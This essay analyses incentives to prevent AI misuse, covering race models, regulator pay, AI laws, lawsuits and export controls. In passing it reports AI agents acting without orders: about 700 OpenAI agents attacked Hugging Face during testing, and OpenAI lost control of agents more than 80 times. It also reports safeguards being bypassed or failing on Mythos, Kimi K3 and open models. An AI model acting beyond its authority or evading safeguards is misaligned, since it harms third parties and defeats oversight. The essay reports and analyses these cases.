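These findings apply to AI mainly when an attacker still needs something that people can withhold, such as access to a hosted model. No one can withhold an open-weight model once it has been released.

| Measure | What it depends on | Closed, hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors | Everyone passes a checkpoint on every attempt | The company can check every request | No checkpoint after the download |
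| Takedowns | Customers lose access and trust | Companies can close accounts | Existing copies keep working |
| Warnings | The right people see them at the right time | They could appear in the chat | Mostly limited to download and search pages |
| Export controls | Goods cross a border | States can regulate a few suppliers | Files cross borders in minutes |
| DNA and precursor controls | Attackers need physical materials | Still works | Still works |
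| Ransom bans | Attackers need victims' money | Still works | Still works |

A booter that had been shut down needed a new web address and its old customers to resume business, but someone with a copy of a capable model needs neither to keep using it. Police could shut down a site that distributes the model, but that would not affect people who already have it. For open-weight models, efforts to deny attackers the means to attack therefore have to come before release or at a later step, such as buying materials.

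Attackers should find it easier to switch from hosted to open-weight models than from hijacking to kidnapping, which takes different skills. The main drawback for them is that open-weight models are weaker, lagging by six months to a year on Epoch AI's estimate. Safeguards on hosted models may therefore mostly delay attacks rather than prevent them. The delay is useful mainly if governments use it to make DNA screening compulsory or to help small organisations fix their software.

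Ransom bans work the same way whatever tools the attacker uses, but the cheaper an attack is, the more payments a ban must prevent to deter it. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of an attack from $10,000 to $100. To keep the break-even ransom at $200,000, a ban would have to reduce the chance of payment from 5% to 0.05%. Halving payments would have seriously hurt attackers at the old cost, but would hardly affect them at the new one.

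The results on motive probably carry over to AI better than the results on methods. The 1973 measures clearly reduced hijackings by people without a terrorist purpose, and the advertisements worked on teenagers who were only half aware that they were breaking the law. AI companies could test warnings by showing them to a random half of the users who ask about illegal attacks and comparing what the two halves do next. I expect a useful effect on the curious and very little on committed terrorists. Warnings will also reach fewer people as attackers leave more of the work to AI agents, and the threat of prison doesn't deter an agent that breaks into a computer.

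Dozens of governments had to cooperate to stop the Khan network because its work was so scattered. By contrast, only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so a few governments could set the rules for releasing them. But authorities could still intercept the network's goods at sea, whereas nobody can stop a model from spreading once it is public. Regulation could also come too late. Malaysia passed its export control law six years after Resolution 1540, and in six years open-weight models could far surpass today's best closed ones.

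## What AI developers gain or lose by preventing misuse

AI companies can make misuse harder, but they pay for every safeguard while other people get most of the benefit. A safeguard takes staff and computing power, may delay a release, and annoys honest customers whose requests the model refuses. If it stops an attack, the company may never find out, and the people it saved were probably not customers. Most of the harm from misuse is therefore an externality, and a company that considers only its own profits will do too little to prevent it.

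Courts can make a company pay for the harm it enables, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of damage on average, so it is worth the cost to society. But the company can't lose more than $100 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs.

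Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a rival. Being first also brings prestige, which attracts investors and researchers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI companies are racing to be seen as having the world's leading model, and they depend on investors' confidence because they spend far more than they earn. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026.

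Companies have some selfish reasons to work on safety. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list three such incentives, which are reputation, regulation and usefulness, since some safety research also makes a product better. They counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Only two were about unlearning, which makes a model worse at dangerous tasks. The companies may have kept some work on misuse secret to avoid helping attackers, but we would expect this pattern if usefulness matters a lot.

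### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

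A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

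**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

Information also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to catch up, and a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

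These results depend on the assumption that one team takes the whole prize. Real AI companies share a market, so coming second hurts them less. The results also depend on teams choosing their level of safety only once, and on safety always slowing them down. But some misuse safeguards, such as monitoring accounts, cost money and needn't slow down research.

In another respect the model is too optimistic about misuse. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero. A real developer could survive a terrorist attack that used its AI, so it has less to fear than the firms in the model, which cut corners even though a disaster would leave them with nothing.

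### When unsafe conduct spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study a race between developers who either always take precautions or never do. In this kind of model, players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best move. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed v, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

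If the final prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way, we can ignore the smaller terms. Let 1 be what each of two safe developers earns per round by sharing the prize. The payoffs to a developer are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2v(1 − p) | v(1 − p) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v. But safe conduct spreads only if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

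If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe conduct prevails. At a 60% risk, for example, an unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival but would earn only 1 if both were safe. Other developers copy the unsafe one, and they all end up with 0.6.

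When the chance of a setback is above 78%, fear of one is enough to make developers act safely. When it is below 33%, the model implies that rules do harm, because developers as a group gain from taking the risk. If the prize is far off, earnings along the way count for more and safe conduct spreads more easily. In some of these long races, encouraging developers to take more risks would raise welfare.

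But "welfare" here is the average payoff of the developers, and the public isn't in the model. Han and colleagues got similar results when the developers shared the setback, but the harm still stayed among them. With misuse, most of the victims are outsiders. A developer might face a 5% chance of ruin from a release that puts millions of other people in danger. In the model, that release would fall in the zone where regulation is a mistake.

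*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) then models safe developers who can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, though doing so also slows the safe developers somewhat. Severe enough punishment made safe development prevail throughout the dilemma zone, but punishment could also hold back useful work where the risk was low. Rewards that sped up safe developers avoided that problem. A government could offer careful companies contracts or computing power as similar rewards, but it would first need to know which companies are careful.

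### Whether rivals could slow down by themselves

Real companies can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as the best AI gets further ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either behavior can sustain itself.

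In this model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Most misuse would not do that, so even a very deadly attack might count as "low risk" to the firms. A government could change this by credibly threatening to shut down any company whose carelessness enabled a mass killing. The threat would have the same effect as a larger disaster in the model and might lead the firms to show restraint instead of racing.

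*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds that when rivals would share the catastrophe, they race however large it is. A firm that thinks its rival will release a dangerous system anyway expects the disaster whether or not it holds back, and would lose the profits by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. That objection is strongest when the opponent hasn't yet decided whether to race.

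*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide what they have built, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheat can gain a longer lead before the other side responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't respond. AI companies release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to reality here. In their model, though, if each firm can quickly see the other stop, each is tempted to wait and stop second. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely, until monitoring becomes fast enough for an early stop to work again.

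### How to pay an inspector

Someone has to check that companies follow the rules, and whoever does so has incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal under which AI companies must hire licensed private regulators and the government sets the targets. A regulator can invest in good tests, which costs it 1 unit, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies see which choice the regulator has made before they decide how to behave.

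The obvious way to reward regulators is to pay them a bounty for each offender they catch. Suppose the bounty is 1.2 units, and companies behave safely only when their regulator is competent.

| Regulator's choice | How companies respond | Regulator's profit from bounties | Regulator's profit from a fee it loses for missing an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests in good tests | They behave safely | −1 | 0.2 |
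| Doesn't invest | They cut corners | 0 | 0 |

When regulators are paid a bounty for each offence they catch, a competent regulator deters the offenders it depends on for income. It then stops investing in good tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator a fee and taking it back if the government discovers an offence that the regulator missed. The fee only has to be larger than the cost of good tests. If it is much larger, regulators also inspect thoroughly where the danger is small, which slows down harmless work. Even a well-chosen fee doesn't keep every regulator alert, because regulators have less reason to test carefully once companies have become reliably safe.

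The scheme requires the government to find out what regulators missed. It will eventually discover ordinary faults, but a bad regulator could collect its fee for twenty years before a catastrophic misuse of AI revealed its failures. The government would have to look for weak safeguards itself, for example with undercover tests like the GAO's.

### What the AI laws reward

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

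SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company can break its plan only if the plan contains definite commitments. Publication partly offsets this, since customers and journalists can compare plans. Zhang observes that the effectiveness of such plans is largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would follow them under pressure.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are tiny for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. A company might break the rules and accept the fine to gain a week's lead over its rivals, if it weren't more worried about bad publicity.

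The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

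A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it get more legal certainty and probably an easier relationship with the regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | What it rewards |
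|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publishing a plan, keeping to it and reporting incidents |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, from 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations sold or released in the EU | Testing models and reducing risks |
| EU code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Following a recognised route to compliance |

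Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in two years could match the performance of a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations while using an eighth as many. California's main duties would no longer cover the new model, which would be only just above the European threshold. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but they would have to do so repeatedly.

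American states also risk losing their powers over AI. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but one weaker than the state laws it replaced would give them less reason to take care.

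### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability has an advantage over detailed rules, because a company that might have to pay for harm has reason to use whatever safeguard works best. But whoever sues has to prove the company was responsible. After an attack, the company can argue that the attacker's deliberate crime was the real cause, or that a search engine would have helped just as much. Liability therefore gives companies more reason to prevent harm when a court could trace it to them.

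Legal liability is especially effective once a company has been warned. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman alleges that OpenAI called her report about a dangerous user "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict the account. The police later arrested the user over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If she wins, companies will have more reason to act on such reports. They may also have less reason to look for misuse themselves, because it is harder to hold them liable for dangers they didn't know about.

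Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General blames the alleged harms on the company's "quest to win the AI arms race". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product liability claims as the most important of the ten counts. If ChatGPT is legally a product, a victim might only have to prove that it was defective, and not that OpenAI was careless. The claim against Altman matters because a company can go bankrupt and pay for only part of the damage, but the person who made the decision would still have his own money at risk.

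California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns AI agents that acted without orders. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. The attack wasn't misuse, but the same legal arguments could apply to misuse. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, an objection close to an economist's complaint about an externality.

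The penalties could be small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If each incident counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe about $400,000. A court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of customers misled, and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works, which probably worry the company more.

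OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who points to the detailed technical and independent reports that the company has since published. The state's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own findings against it, so other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing only 27 of the incidents, so concealment is risky too. Compulsory reporting reduces the incentive to publish less, because a company can't avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet while its rivals disclose their incidents.

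Insurance could in principle make AI companies more careful, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster can inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Some American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Policies also limit how much they pay out, so the worst outcomes remain uninsured.

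American law requires owners of nuclear reactors to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law also caps the owners' liability, so the public bears any losses above the cap. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one company's failure. But it would be hard to collect contributions from foreign companies, or from small ones that give their models away.

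### Vetted users and delayed releases

Many of the most dangerous abilities are also useful, so a developer that removes them loses honest customers. Restricting these abilities to vetted users keeps some of the revenue. Zhang gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities but offered to selected organisations for defensive work. Criminals tried and failed to get an unreleased Claude model, which suggests that such restrictions can hold, at least for a while.

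Identity checks are a milder measure that makes it easier for the police to find an attacker and harder for a banned user to open a new account. They work best on people who fear arrest. A determined group can get past them with stolen documents or a front company, and state employees may have genuine credentials. Checks also put off people with good reasons for privacy, such as dissidents, who may go to a competitor that doesn't check identity.

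Vetting also tends to favour well-known institutions. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but the maintainers of a small, widely used piece of free software may have nobody to fill in the forms, even though an attack on it could affect thousands of companies. A developer has little commercial reason to seek them out, so a government that wants them to have access may have to pay for it.

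In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause costs Anthropic revenue, since rivals can sell to the customers it turns away. But it doesn't prove that companies will restrain themselves without laws, because Anthropic can still sell restricted access, gains in reputation if people see it as careful, and can end the pause whenever it likes.

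Amodei wants Congress to pass rules that bind every AI developer. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In terms of the race models, a common rule lets each company slow down without falling behind its competitors.

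David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that an industry is shaping regulation to suit itself. Fudenberg and Koh note similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading firms and their profits.

The charge has some merit, because testing a model costs a small company about as much as a large one. A revenue threshold like California's would avoid most of this problem. The waiting period would restrict the leading companies most, though it might also preserve their lead if everyone had to wait. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and the public should care more about whether the rules would reduce the danger than about why Amodei wants them. Legislators could remove much of the suspicion by assigning the testing to people whom the leading companies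 neither choose nor pay.

### The dispute over open-weight models

None of these restrictions works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and Zhang points out that users can train it not to refuse requests. A developer that publishes its model's weights also avoids the cost of monitoring and the embarrassment of finding misuse, gains prestige, and weakens competitors who charge for access.

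Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available, is small. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025 and concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. On one test of practical biological knowledge, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but other companies' open-weight models did about as well. Each release can therefore look harmless compared with the last one, even as the total danger grows. If ten developers in turn each increase the danger by 10%, it grows to about 2.6 times its original level.

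There are good arguments for releasing model weights openly. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for flaws, small companies can adapt it cheaply, and hospitals and governments can run it without sending private data to a foreign company. Openness also keeps a few firms from controlling a technology that everyone depends on, which people who worry about the misuse of power can count as a safety benefit.

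In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, supporters of open weights defended them in two public letters. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, wanted safeguards to depend on a model's abilities, its users and how they deploy it, rather than on whether its weights are public. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models are points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and free models take customers from companies that charge for theirs.

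The argument about defence is stronger for software than for biology. Defenders can use an open model to find flaws and fix them, although an attacker needs only one that they missed. A better model doesn't protect people from a virus nearly as quickly, because they still need vaccines, masks and hospital beds. It would make sense to judge releases by subject and be strictest about biology. For example, developers could leave dangerous biological material out of the training data and still publish models that are good at programming.

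Open-weight models are still weaker at hacking than closed ones, but the gap is closing. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models would help an ordinary customer less than they helped the testers.

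### Export controls and the cost to defenders

Kimi K3 also shows the limits of national rules. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco, but it has little power over one in Beijing that publishes its model online. The EU can threaten a foreign developer's sales in Europe, but this matters less to a company that gives its model away. Chinese developers have to obey Chinese law, but that law was not written to protect Americans or Europeans. A developer in a strict country can argue that its restraint would only give the market to a less careful competitor.

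The United States has tried to control foreign access to American models. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos and another model, Fable, to any foreign person. The department reportedly acted because somebody had found a way round the safeguards, exposing the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

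The order probably did more to make developers care about safeguards than any fine could. For a time, Anthropic lost all sales of its two best models, and when Fable returned to international customers on 1 July, it had tighter safeguards. But the government had published no criteria, so other developers couldn't tell how good their safeguards had to be. They could also conclude that it is dangerous to let anyone find out about a flaw.

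Some of the harm fell on defenders. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning, some in the middle of a task. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best AI is becoming part of national defence against hackers. In July 2025, for example, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its makers fixed it before attackers could use it. Companies that investigate break-ins report that AI has cut the time this takes from hours to minutes.

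Meanwhile, attackers could still use open-weight models or ordinary accounts with other companies. So a country can lose the best tools for defence while its enemies keep tools that are nearly as good for attack. The interruption in June probably did only modest harm, because it was short and much defensive work doesn't need the strongest model. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic neglect, such as old software and default passwords, which export rules don't affect.

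A longer ban would do more harm, and even the threat of one changes what other countries do. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own systems because the United States could deny them GPS. Very few countries can afford to train a leading AI model, so most of them will turn to open-weight models as a fallback, which increases demand for models that nobody can monitor or recall.

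A government could reduce this harm by deciding beforehand which defenders keep access in an emergency. In June, the exemption for trusted partners came two weeks after the order and covered only Mythos. A standing list of hospitals, power companies, security teams and allied agencies would let the government cut off suspicious users quickly without weakening the defenses of those they might attack.
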